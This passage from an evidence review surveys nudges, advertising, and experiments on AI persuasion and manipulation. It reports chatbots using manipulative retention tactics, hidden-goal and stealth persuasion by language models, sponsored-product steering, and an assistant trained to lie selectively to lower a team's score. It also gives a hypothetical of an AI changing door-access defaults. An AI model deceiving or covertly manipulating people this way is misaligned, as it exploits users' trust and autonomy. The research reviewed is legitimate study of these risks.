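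Even 1.4 points may be a slight overestimate. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, found suggestive but inconclusive statistical evidence that the units had reported some results selectively, mostly by leaving out nudges that backfired. But the figure may also understate what nudges can do, because DellaVigna and Linos excluded the only trial that changed a default, and the units could rarely run such trials.

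### What an average near zero can hide

An average effect of zero could mean that no nudge does anything, or that some help and others backfire. Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) criticises both 2022 corrections for reporting the average without the spread. It calculates that, under the model Maier's team used, the true effects of different nudges have a standard deviation of about 0.3.

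If the effects follow a bell curve with that spread and a mean of 0.04, roughly 30% of nudges have a $d$ above 0.2, and about 21% backfire by at least as much. A designer who picks a nudge at random gains almost nothing on average, but one who tests ten on enough people and keeps the best can expect a $d$ of about 0.5.

But only 9% of the observed effects are negative, whereas the bell curve implies that nearly half of the true effects are. Either researchers have hidden many failures, or most nudges have little effect and a few have a large one. Replication Index points out that we can't tell from the data which explanation is right. Szaszi and colleagues add that much of the apparent variation may come from publication bias, which would leave designers with fewer good nudges to find.

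Some of the spread also comes from grouping different kinds of interventions together. In *Meaningless Means #1*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022) traced the largest effect on food choices in Mertens's data, a $d$ of 3.08, to a study in which researchers served some cafeteria customers 50% more pasta and found that they ate more. The scientist who ran the study replied that it had not involved nudging. A restaurant owner can't learn the effect of either larger portions or a rearranged vegetarian menu from an average of the two.

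Large trials of single messages are more useful. In an experiment with 100,000 British taxpayers, described by Brignull, the most effective of five reminder letters told people that nine in ten paid on time and that they were in the very small minority who had not. It did more than twice as well as the next best letter, which mentioned only the nine in ten. In another trial, over a million people who had just renewed their vehicle tax online saw one of eight invitations to join the organ donor register. A bare invitation got 2.3% of them to register. The best version added two sentences, one of which asked whether they would accept a transplant if they needed one, and got 3.2%. That is 9,000 more registrations per million visitors.

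### Advertising

Advertisers have tried to exploit biases for longer than anyone in government, and they have more money for testing. They still find it hard to measure what their adverts achieve. Comparing people who saw an advert with people who did not can overstate its effect, because advertisers target likely buyers, who would have bought more anyway. When eBay stopped paying for adverts on searches for its own name, 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free search results just below.

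Random assignment solves that problem, but the estimates can still be very imprecise. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 online experiments with large American retailers and brokerages. Most of the experiments reached millions of customers, yet the median 95% interval for the return on investment was more than 100 percentage points wide, enough to include both a large loss and a large profit. The intervals were wide because sales vary so much between individuals. Most people buy nothing in a given month and a few buy a lot, so the standard deviation of sales was often ten times the mean.

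Suppose customers spend 7 dollars each on average during a campaign, with a standard deviation of 70 dollars. The campaign costs 14 cents per person and the shop keeps half of each sale, so it needs 28 cents of extra sales per person to break even. By the general form of the rule of thumb used earlier, the number of people needed in each group to detect that increase is

$$n \approx \frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{16\times 70^2}{0.28^2} = 1{,}000{,}000.$$

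That is enough to distinguish breaking even from wasting the whole budget. Distinguishing a 25% profit from breaking even requires detecting a 7-cent difference, which takes 16 million people per group.

The well-measured effects of advertising are mostly small. For a typical established consumer brand in the United States, doubling television advertising would raise sales by about 1%, and more than four in five brands lose money on the last dollar they spend on it. Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck ran 59 experiments on political adverts with 34,000 people during the 2016 presidential campaign. Seeing an advert moved a candidate's rating by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effect on voting intentions, 0.7 percentage points, was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman concluded from 49 field experiments that the average effect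 of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. These figures average over everyone who received the same message, so they don't measure the effect of matching adverts to a viewer's personality.

Some adverts work better than others, but people are bad at guessing which. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues analysed a complete archive of 617 adverts that American campaigns had tested on more than 500,000 people. Popular theories of what makes an advert persuasive poorly predicted which adverts would work best, and the best theory for one election could fail in the next. Campaigns did better by testing their adverts than by relying on these theories.

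An advert can be profitable even if its effect is tiny. If it costs one cent to show somebody an advert and each extra sale brings in 100 dollars of profit, the advertiser breaks even with one extra buyer in 10,000. If 1% of people would have bought the product anyway, an experiment would need about 16 million people in each group to confirm an effect of that size. A company can therefore run an advert for years without being able to tell whether it is making or losing money. Rewording a government letter that has to go out anyway costs close to nothing, so almost any gain is worth having.

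### Chatbots that want you to stay

Chatbots can use the same tricks in conversation. To measure how often they do, Esben Kran and colleagues built DarkBench, a set of 660 test prompts published in 2025. It covers six behaviours, including favouring the developer's own products, encouraging the user to treat the chatbot as a friend, and "sneaking", which means changing a text's meaning when the user only asked for a rephrasing. Across 14 models from five companies, the researchers found such behaviour in 48% of conversations. Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, and sycophancy the least common, at 13%.

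These figures describe what the models wrote and don't measure its effect on people. A chatbot that praises its maker may be no more effective than a television advert. In addition, other language models scored the responses, the prompts encouraged the behaviour, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues did measure an effect in a 2025 study of how companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, reply when a user says goodbye. In roughly four out of ten of the 1,200 farewells they examined on six popular apps, the chatbot tried to keep the user from leaving. It might remark on how soon the user was leaving, hint at something it had been about to reveal, or write as if it were gripping the user's arm. One of the six apps, designed for wellbeing, never did this, so companion apps can evidently operate without it.

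The team then had 3,300 American adults chat with a bot that either answered their goodbyes in one of these ways or let them go. The manipulative replies produced up to 14 times as many further messages. The multiple is so large partly because people whose bot let them go had little reason to write again. Those who stayed were mostly curious or annoyed, and they did not enjoy the conversation more. Participants also regarded the clingier replies as manipulative and said they would be more likely to abandon such an app, so these replies, like the aggressive sign-up screens, can hold people's attention briefly but lose them as customers.

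Users' goodbyes showed when they were vulnerable, and a stock reply was enough to influence them. Since January 2026, California law has required companion chatbots like these to remind users known to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break.

### Who writes the form

Advertisers and designers get larger and more dependable effects by changing what happens when people do nothing, or how hard it is to do something else. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* reports an average $d$ of 0.58 for defaults and 0.67 for making an option inconvenient, although the intervals are wide and the second figure comes from only five results. Messages that appeal to fear of missing out, to what others do or to how a number sounds sometimes work well, but their average effects are much smaller, and the sender has to test them to find out whether they work.

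Anyone with an address list can send a message, but setting a default or hiding a button requires control of the form, the website or the conversation. An outsider who writes to a company's staff about their pensions should expect an effect of about 1.4 points, as the nudge units found, while the person who designs the enrolment form may get 27. Much of what looks like skill at exploiting a bias therefore comes from control over the setting in which people choose. For a related reason, Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, warn against giving up on nudges too early. They think well-controlled environments are the best place to measure what such methods can do, including when used by people who mean harm.

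Even a designer with full control depends on what people want. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a nudge works better when it points to something people already wanted, and telling them about the nudge makes no difference. Defaults are more useful for decisions that people make once and then forget, such as joining a pension plan, than for things they have to do every day.

The guard at the door is a poor target for this kind of influence because the door stays shut if he does nothing. A system that ran the building's access software could change the default by opening the door to every scheduled visitor unless he objected within 30 seconds. An intruder on the visitor list would then get in if the guard was busy or assumed that somebody had checked the list.

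## What makes language models persuasive?

An AI system that can't control people's surroundings or the forms they fill in has to influence them by talking to them. In the largest experiments so far, language models changed people's minds most when they made the most factual claims, and psychological tactics added surprisingly little. This suggests that models don't persuade people mainly by exploiting biases, since we would then expect flattery, fear and appeals to popular opinion to work best.

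### Size, training and instructions

In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg of the UK AI Security Institute and colleagues published experiments on 76,977 British adults, who discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Each participant rated a policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a model that argued for it, and rated it again. On average, a conversation left people 9.4 points more favourable to the proposal than a control group. This figure is a difference in average ratings, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

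Bigger models were only slightly more persuasive. Each tenfold increase in training computation added about 1.59 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points, apparently because OpenAI had changed the later stages of training, which shape how a model answers. Gaining 3.5 points from size alone would take about 160 times the computation.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. Models told simply to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.34 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.60. By the same calculation, getting that gain from a larger model would take about 26 times the computation.

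Moral reframing and deep canvassing, two methods borrowed from human campaigners, did worse than the plain instruction. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing draws out the listener's views at length before arguing. Both require finding out what the listener cares about, which takes up part of a short conversation. Models that presented a lot of evidence did better.

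Hackenburg's team also tried a method that does involve prediction. They trained GPT-4o on 56,283 of the conversations to estimate how persuasive each possible reply would be. At every turn, another model wrote 12 or 20 candidate replies, and this "reward model" picked the one it scored highest. This raised a version of Meta's Llama with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o. The reward model estimates which reply is likely to work best with people in similar conversations, which doesn't require forecasting what the listener will say next. Training models to imitate 9,270 highly persuasive conversations made them more accurate but not detectably more persuasive.

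Changes that made a model more persuasive usually also led it to make more fact-checkable claims per conversation (its claim density). Claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the versions and instructions tested, and 75% among models that their developers had trained further. The most persuasive combinations moved people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5. They made about 22 claims per conversation, compared with an average of fewer than six. The researchers randomly assigned the instructions but not the claims, so part of the effect may come from something else that the instructions changed.

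Models from different developers also vary in persuasiveness. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign adverts. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

### Against debaters and canvassers

If persuasion depends mainly on the volume of information, models should have a large advantage over people, who type slowly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by comparing recent models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with human persuaders. Participants discussed one of ten British policy proposals in a text chat, typically for about 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell them whether their partner was human.

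The human persuaders were skilled or experienced. One group had come through a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the ten proposals, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. The canvassers had each held around 10,000 conversations with the public. The table shows each group's effect compared with a chat about a non-political topic, and the AI's lead over that group.

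| Human persuaders | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

During eight hours of coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their results improved too little to rule out chance. No individual human persuader had an estimated effect higher than the AI's average.

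The debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. The researchers then made the AI wait 92 seconds and write about 55 words, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It made about 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37. Participants' ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned each dropped by about 12 points, roughly twice as much as their ratings of how well it understood them.

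This is strong evidence that the AI's lead depends on speed and length, but weaker evidence that it depends on the number of claims, because the restriction changed all three at once. The published figures imply that the coached debaters made only about five claims per conversation, fewer than half as many as the slowed-down AI, yet were equally persuasive. So either their claims were individually more persuasive or something else they did was persuasive.

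The AI's advantage extended to small donations. In another experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising company each tried to get people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the company had raised over £800,000. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI by 21.3 pence. The AI was instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation would achieve. Participants rated it above the canvassers on all 14 questions about how it had persuaded them, from emotion to information, so we can't tell from their answers which approach worked. Giving away a few pence of an unexpected bonus is also much easier than making a painful sacrifice.

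### True and false claims

The claims don't have to be true to persuade people, and the most persuasive set-ups in the 2025 experiments were often the least accurate. An automated fact-checker, whose scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of about 467,000 claims as accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to focus on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The 3.5-point gain in persuasiveness between the two versions of GPT-4o came with a 12.5-percentage-point drop in the share of accurate claims.

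When Hackenburg's team told a large Llama model to make up information, its conversations became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Across the experiments, inaccurate claims gave no extra benefit once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Falsehoods therefore look like a by-product of making many claims, perhaps because a model that has to produce as many relevant facts as possible runs out of accurate ones.

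The 2026 experiments gave a similar result. The number of claims predicted how persuasive each group of humans or models was ($R^2$ = 0.89) better than the number of accurate claims did ($R^2$ = 0.75). These scores come from group averages, so they don't show how well anyone could predict an individual's reaction. The gap between them is also weak evidence by itself, because there were only 13 groups and a persuader who makes many claims usually makes many accurate ones too. But participants' ratings support the same conclusion. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

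### Evidence or a sign of a strong case?

Hackenburg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for why more claims would be more persuasive, and say their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little weight to the case. A longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular listener finds convincing. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without evaluating the arguments themselves.

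If a long list works because it is more likely to contain the right argument, a persuader can make many claims instead of predicting which one will work. For illustration, suppose each claim has a 3% chance of changing a listener's mind. With 12 claims, the chance that at least one succeeds is $1-0.97^{12}$, or about 31%, and with 37 claims it is about 68%. An attacker who writes to many employees has the same advantage, except that here all the attempts are on one person.

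If people instead treat the number of arguments as a sign of quality, the models are exploiting a bias after all. Counting arguments is a reasonable shortcut when they take a lot of work to produce, because someone who can list 37 facts has usually studied the subject. It becomes misleading when a machine can list 37 facts about anything in seconds.

If listeners can't tell false claims from true ones, false claims will persuade under all three explanations, because people treat any claim they believe as evidence. The success of false claims therefore wouldn't favour the explanation that claims work as a sign of strength.

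In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to find out what makes a language model persuasive by removing one feature of a conversation at a time. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, and then GPT-4 argued against it. Belief fell by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale. It fell by about as much when the researchers told the model to inform rather than persuade, or presented the conversation as a debate. When the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it told many more stories and appealed more to empathy, but belief fell by only 3.8 points.

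Hause Lin's team found a similar result in its election experiments, which are described in PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Conversations of about six minutes moved American voters by nearly four points on a 100-point scale, and forbidding the chatbots to use facts and evidence cut their effect by more than half.

These experiments show that factual argument matters, but a model that can't use facts also can't appear to have a strong case. Costello and colleagues tested the effect of the number of claims more directly in another condition, where they told the model to keep its replies short. This halved its word count and reduced its claims from about 26 to about 18 per conversation. Belief fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than with the long replies.

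That seems to contradict the idea that more claims persuade better, but the expected loss was small to begin with. In the contest with the debaters, the AI lost 4.2 points when its claims fell from 37 to 12. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, then going from 26.2 claims to 17.7 should cost about

$$4.2\times\frac{\ln(26.2/17.7)}{\ln(37/12)}\approx 1.5 \text{ points}.$$

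The experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, and a loss of 1.5 points is at the edge of what its results allow. The results for shorter replies are therefore only mild evidence against the importance of the number of claims. A better test would compare many weak claims with a few strong ones at the same length.

People's willingness to argue back may also matter. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to another person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less and changed their minds more. Many thought an AI's position was fixed, so they saw little point in trying to change it. This effect can't easily explain why the AI beat the debaters, since nobody had told those participants which partners were AIs, though some may have guessed from the long,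 instant replies.

Long, fast messages also leave people less time to think of objections. Psychologists have found that opinions formed without much thought tend to fade sooner, so if the AI had persuaded people by overwhelming them, its effects should have faded faster than the humans'. Hackenburg and colleagues found that they did not. This is some evidence that people were responding to the content of the arguments, though the humans' remaining effects were too small to measure well.

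### Do manipulative tactics help?

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose definitions of manipulation appeared earlier, tested manipulative tactics directly. They ran nine studies on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants formed a view on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third read cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option.

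In half of those conversations, the researchers told Gemini not to invent information or deceive anyone. In the other half, they told it to use specific manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false urgency, social pressure, and "othering" (turning people against some group). A second language model then checked the policy conversations for eight such cues and found at least one in 8.8% of responses under the milder instructions and in 30.3% under the manipulative ones.

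The extra cues made no detectable difference to policy opinions, willingness to sign a petition, or donations. Under both sets of instructions, the model changed opinions and got people to sign the petition more often than the cards did. The manipulative instructions did work better than the milder ones at strengthening people's existing leanings about the funds and at reversing their preferences between supplements. Under the milder instructions, the health conversations were worse than the cards at strengthening a preference, perhaps because the model's safety training had made it repetitive on medical topics.

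People were less likely to shift toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it used othering or tried to make them distrust their surroundings. These correlations don't show that fear backfires, because a model may appeal to fear when it is already failing to persuade. The researchers also didn't adjust for the number of correlations they tested, and they revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

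Fear and urgency can work for con artists, who usually make the threat believable first, for instance by posing as a police officer or a bank. In Akbulut's studies, the participants knew they were taking part in research, and a chatbot had little to threaten them with. A more skilful manipulator might also have done better than Gemini. The studies do show that counting manipulative cues is a poor way to measure how much influence a model has. A developer who trained a model to avoid all eight cues might make it more honest without making it much less persuasive.

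### Hidden and open persuasion

In the experiments so far, people knew they were having a conversation about a particular topic. A chatbot that millions of people use every day could instead slip in arguments while helping them with recipes and homework. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

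Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The true effect of the hidden persuasion could well be zero. By the rule of thumb used earlier, detecting an effect as small as 0.034 would take about 14,000 people per group, though fewer if the researchers adjust for people's earlier opinions.

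Given the same amount of conversation, secrecy probably helps the persuader. The comparison doesn't show otherwise, because the open conversation put the policy in front of everyone, while the hidden persuader had to wait for someone to mention it, and few people regularly discuss economic policy with a chatbot. According to *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them reduced its effect by at least an estimated two points on each of the 60 British policy issues tested. A simpler label made little difference. In another experiment, on 2,144 Americans, the strongest of several warnings about bias in language models reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%.

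When Costello and colleagues told people that the AI would try to change their minds, its persuasive effect fell by an estimated 1.8 points. That drop was not clearly different from zero, but the real one could be two or three points. Warnings seem to weaken persuasion but not come close to eliminating it.

Hidden persuasion can work much better when people are already making the choice that the chatbot is meant to influence. In Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro (2026), *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 people chose a book to receive from an online catalogue, using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". Persuasion by the chatbots nearly tripled how often people chose a sponsored book. Someone looking for a book has asked for suggestions and may not much mind which one they get.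 They have also raised the topic themselves, which most of Velez's participants may rarely have done.

### Fading effects and scarce attention

Persuasion can also wear off. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked their participants about the same policies again, between five and ten months after the conversations, with a median of ten. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. About four and a half months after the conversations about donating, participants could give away part of a new £1 bonus. Those who had talked to the AI gave no more than those who had talked to a canvasser, and neither group clearly gave more than the control group.

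Losing 85% of the effect matters a great deal to someone who wants lasting loyalty, but less to someone who needs a single action. A donor who changes their mind in March can't take back the money they gave in October, and a vote counts even if the voter regrets it a week later. Persuaders who need long-term support would have to keep talking to people, and no one yet knows whether repeated conversations would strengthen the effect or people would tire of them.

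In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026), the Oxford researcher Felix Simon argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that persuading one voter with a language model would cost between 48 and 75 dollars, compared with about 100 dollars by traditional methods. The saving is modest because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which a language model does little to reduce.

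Tadepalli (2026) goes further in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, arguing that there is no evidence of strong AI persuasion outside experiments, although every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models. This is a fair challenge to anyone who expects a 13-point effect in an experiment to become a 13-point swing in an election. The lack of evidence is less convincing as proof that such persuasion isn't happening, because even advertisers with millions of customers struggle to measure small effects. Velez's experiment is better evidence for Tadepalli's view, since it measured what happened when people used a chatbot in their own time.

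### How much computation does this take?

The AI wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation with a participant, which would take the debaters almost an hour of continuous writing. The debaters understood the issues well and had a lifetime's experience of other people, but they couldn't produce relevant facts fast enough. The AI lost its lead when it had to write as slowly as the debaters, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it had won by predicting what participants were thinking.

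This kind of superhuman ability needs little computation by present standards. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model is small enough to run on a good laptop, and on its own it had about two-thirds of the effect of the average set-up in the 2025 experiments. Raising its effect to 9 points took more computation than the model's size suggests, because it wrote a dozen or more candidate replies each time and GPT-4o, a much larger model, chose between them. Still, anyone who could pay for ordinary access to GPT-4o could have built the same system. Companies can't prevent this kind of persuasion just by restricting their largest models.

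Even a single message can achieve most of the persuasive effect of a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, conversations were between 41% and 52% more persuasive than a single message written by the same model, so the message alone achieved about two-thirds of the effect. Costello and colleagues found that one tailored message kept an estimated 79% of the effect of a conversation about a conspiracy theory. Argyle et al. (2025) found no clear gain from interaction over one generic message. A persuader who can't hold a conversation with every target could therefore send a good message instead.

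More training computation makes models more persuasive, but slowly. If each tenfold increase continued to add 1.59 points, doubling the average effect of 9.4 points through size alone would take more than 800,000 times as much computation. That is far beyond the models tested, so the trend may not hold. Better training has already produced larger gains than size, and a future system might discover methods that none of these models used. Models that are already more persuasive than champion debaters needed little computation, which counts against the argument that limits on computation will keep AI from being persuasive.

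An AI's advantage from producing more information may be smaller outside text. People can read much faster than anyone can type, so an AI that writes instantly gains a lot over a human typist. On the telephone, both have to speak at a speed the listener can follow. If the AI's lead comes mostly from delivering more information per minute, a good human caller might match it, at least in a single conversation.

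## Does a better model of the person give more influence?

The language models in these experiments changed people's minds without forecasting what anyone would say, but they might have done better with a good forecast. A fair test would give several influencers the same means of influence and vary only how well they understand their targets. A contest between research groups came close to such a test.

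Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, announced the Choice Engineering Competition, in which entrants would try to get people to choose one of two options, the target, as often as possible. Each participant in the experiment would choose between the two options on a screen 100 times and earn one cent whenever the chosen option carried a reward. Participants would never see what the other option would have paid. The entrants decided when each option carried a reward, but they couldn't make the target pay better overall, because each option had to carry exactly 25 rewards over the 100 choices.

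All the influence therefore had to come from timing. An obvious plan is to put the target's rewards at the start and the other option's rewards at the end, so people form a good first impression of the target. There are about $6 \times 10^{46}$ possible schedules, far too many to try, but an entrant only needs to find a good one.

In the fixed track, entrants wrote a reward schedule in advance that was the same for every participant. In the adaptive track, they submitted a program that could place the next rewards based on a participant's choices and rewards so far.

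Dan and Loewenstein first ran simulations with an artificial chooser that learns by a rule called Q-learning. The chooser keeps an estimate $Q$ of how well each option pays. After choosing an option and getting a reward $r$, which is 1 or 0, it changes that option's estimate to

$$Q + \alpha\,(r - Q),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how fast it learns. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, an estimate of 0.5 rises to 0.55 after a reward and falls to 0.45 without one. The chooser picks the option with the higher estimate more often, but not always. The table gives the share of its choices that went to the target when the designers used a simple rule, the correct model of the chooser, or a model of a different kind of chooser.

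| Basis of the schedule | Fixed | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| Target's rewards first | 55% | – |
| Correct model | 64% | 70% |
| Wrong model | 53% | 52% |

A correct model helped a good deal, but a wrong one did slightly worse than the simple rule. Even when the designers knew exactly how the chooser learned, it picked their target option only 70% of the time, because its choices are partly random and the designers also had to place 25 rewards on the other option.

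### One contest, two conclusions

With real people, the most successful entry was an adaptive program by Haran Shani-Narkiss and Oren Amsalem, then doctoral students. According to Springer Nature Communities' *Behind RaCaS*, written by one of the pair, colleagues who tried their early schedules kept saying they had figured out the logic. The students guessed that people enjoy feeling they understand a pattern, and built a program around that idea.

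The program first rewards every second choice of the target, then every third, then every fourth, then every fifth, so people who stay with the target keep finding a new pattern. The pattern pauses if they try the other option and resumes when they return. The program hides many of the other option's rewards by placing them at moments when it predicts people will stick with the target, and it leaves the rest until the end.

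Shani-Narkiss and colleagues reported that the 262 people who faced this program chose the target 69.8% of the time. They gained nothing from following the pattern, since they collected about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly averaged 28.

The contest's organisers, however, concluded in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein, 2025) that quantitative models were the most successful way to shape behaviour in this task. Hebrew University's *Beyond intuition* (2025) explains that the best schedule came from CATIE, a model that combines several tendencies, such as sticking with one's last choice, following trends and exploring now and then. This schedule beat those that relied on Q-learning or on intuition alone.

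Both conclusions are defensible because they rest on different tracks. The CATIE schedule won the fixed track, and the students' pattern program won the adaptive one. The program beat the CATIE schedule by about five percentage points, which puts the schedule at roughly 65%. The students also entered fixed schedules they had designed by intuition. The better of these drew about 64%, so the difference between it and the CATIE schedule could be due to chance.

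The contest therefore gives only weak support to a general claim on either side. The model's lead over intuition in the fixed track was small. The pattern program's lead was larger, but unlike the CATIE schedule, it could react to each participant. In the organisers' simulations, the ability to react added six points, slightly more than the program's lead. A fairer test would compare the pattern program with a CATIE program that could also react.

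Neither winner had any information about a participant beforehand. The CATIE schedule was the same for everyone, so it used a model of people in general. The pattern program tracked individuals mainly by checking whether they had just strayed from the target. An influencer can get a model of people in general by studying strangers, which is much easier than modelling the particular person to be influenced.

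### A small network that imitates people

An influencer may not need a psychological theory. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) used the contest's task and the published choices of 484 people who had already done it. They trained a neural network to predict each person's next choice from that person's earlier choices and rewards. They then trained a second network against the first for at least 100,000 steps, which would have taken far too long with real people. The second network learned to place the rewards, still 25 for each option, so that the first network chose the target option.

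The researchers then tried the second network on 157 new people, who chose the target 70% of the time. During each session, the first network kept a running summary of the person's choices, which the second used to place the next rewards.

In simulations, the second network rewarded the target repeatedly at first, then only occasionally, saving rewards for later. Once the imitation had settled on the target, the network assigned the other option's rewards when they would go unnoticed. One simulated person tended to try the other option, find no reward and go straight back to the target, so the network put a reward on the other option just after each of these visits.

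This is prediction in the ordinary sense, since the first network gives a probability for what this person will do next. But it is an approximation that takes very little computation. Dezfouli and colleagues found that ten units were enough to imitate people in this task. By a rough count, such a network has a few hundred adjustable numbers, compared with billions in a language model. It can't be used to explain why someone prefers the target or to predict what they will do outside the task.

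The approximation did have to resemble people. The second network got only 58% of the imitation's choices when trained against a Q-learning chooser, and 55% of a Q-learning chooser's choices when trained against the imitation. This is good evidence that a better model can give more influence, at least in this task.

The second network got 76.4% of the choices against the imitation it had trained on, about six points more than with real people. That gap gives a rough idea of how much influence it lost because the imitation was imperfect, although the new participants may also have differed from the original 484. A perfect model might add more than that by revealing weaknesses that the imitation lacks. The students' hand-written pattern program did as well as the two networks without any practice on simulated people.

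Dezfouli and colleagues tried the method on two other tasks. In one, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. A network that received no information about the person reordered the shapes, which raised the average number of errors in 350 trials from 9.5 to 11.7.

The other task was a game of trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some with a partner. The investment tripled, and the partner decided how much to give back. The researchers trained a network to play the partner and earn as much as possible, practising on a neural network of only three units that imitated the investors. Without being programmed to do so, it learned to repay generously at first and then sharply cut its repayments. It ended with significantly more than a partner that repaid at random.

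### Knowing when to lie

Attackers with different models of the same people have also competed directly. *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025) put university students in teams of three to answer 25 trivia questions with an AI assistant. After discussing each question, the students divided points among themselves and the assistant according to how much they trusted each answer. The team scored the points it had given to whoever was right.

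For ten rounds the assistant was right 75% of the time. In the remaining 15 it secretly tried to lower the team's score. The students would stop trusting it if it lied too often, so it needed to predict how they would react. When it lied, it supported the wrong answer given by the student who had been most accurate so far.

One version of the assistant used a formula from psychological research. If the assistant has been right $n_s$ times and wrong $n_f$ times, the formula puts average trust at

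$$\frac{1 + w_s n_s}{2 + w_s n_s + w_f n_f},$$

where $w_s$ and $w_f$ set how strongly people react to successes and failures. If both are 1, an assistant with eight right answers and two wrong ones has a trust of 9/12, or 75%, and one more mistake lowers this to 69%. The researchers also adjusted the formula for a team in which several members compete for trust. The other version used a small neural network that had learned from data how teams shared out their points.

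The network predicted the teams' behaviour better than the formula-based attacker did, and it also did more damage. Chance alone would produce a gap this large between the two attackers less than one time in 20. Results under the formula-based attacker were not clearly different from results with no attack.

This result suggests that better prediction gives more influence, but there were only 25 teams, 12 facing the formula and 13 facing the network. The two attackers also differed in other ways. The network's version tried only to minimise the score and looked five rounds ahead, while the formula's version had a more complicated goal and planned to the end of the game. The formula was also a weak baseline, because it predicted how students would divide their points less accurately than assuming they would always divide them equally.

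The network worked from the round number and from who had recently been right or wrong, and did not need a profile of any student. Musaffar and colleagues point out that their method depends on learning the correct answer immediately, as in a trivia game. In a hospital or a company, it might take months to find out whose advice was right.

### Showing persuaders what their targets want

An experimenter can simply tell the persuader what the target knows and wants, instead of improving the persuader's forecasts. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, using a game about three policy proposals. The persuader had to get the target to choose proposal A. The target preferred C at first and would have preferred B if it knew everything. It would choose A only if the persuader revealed certain facts and withheld others.

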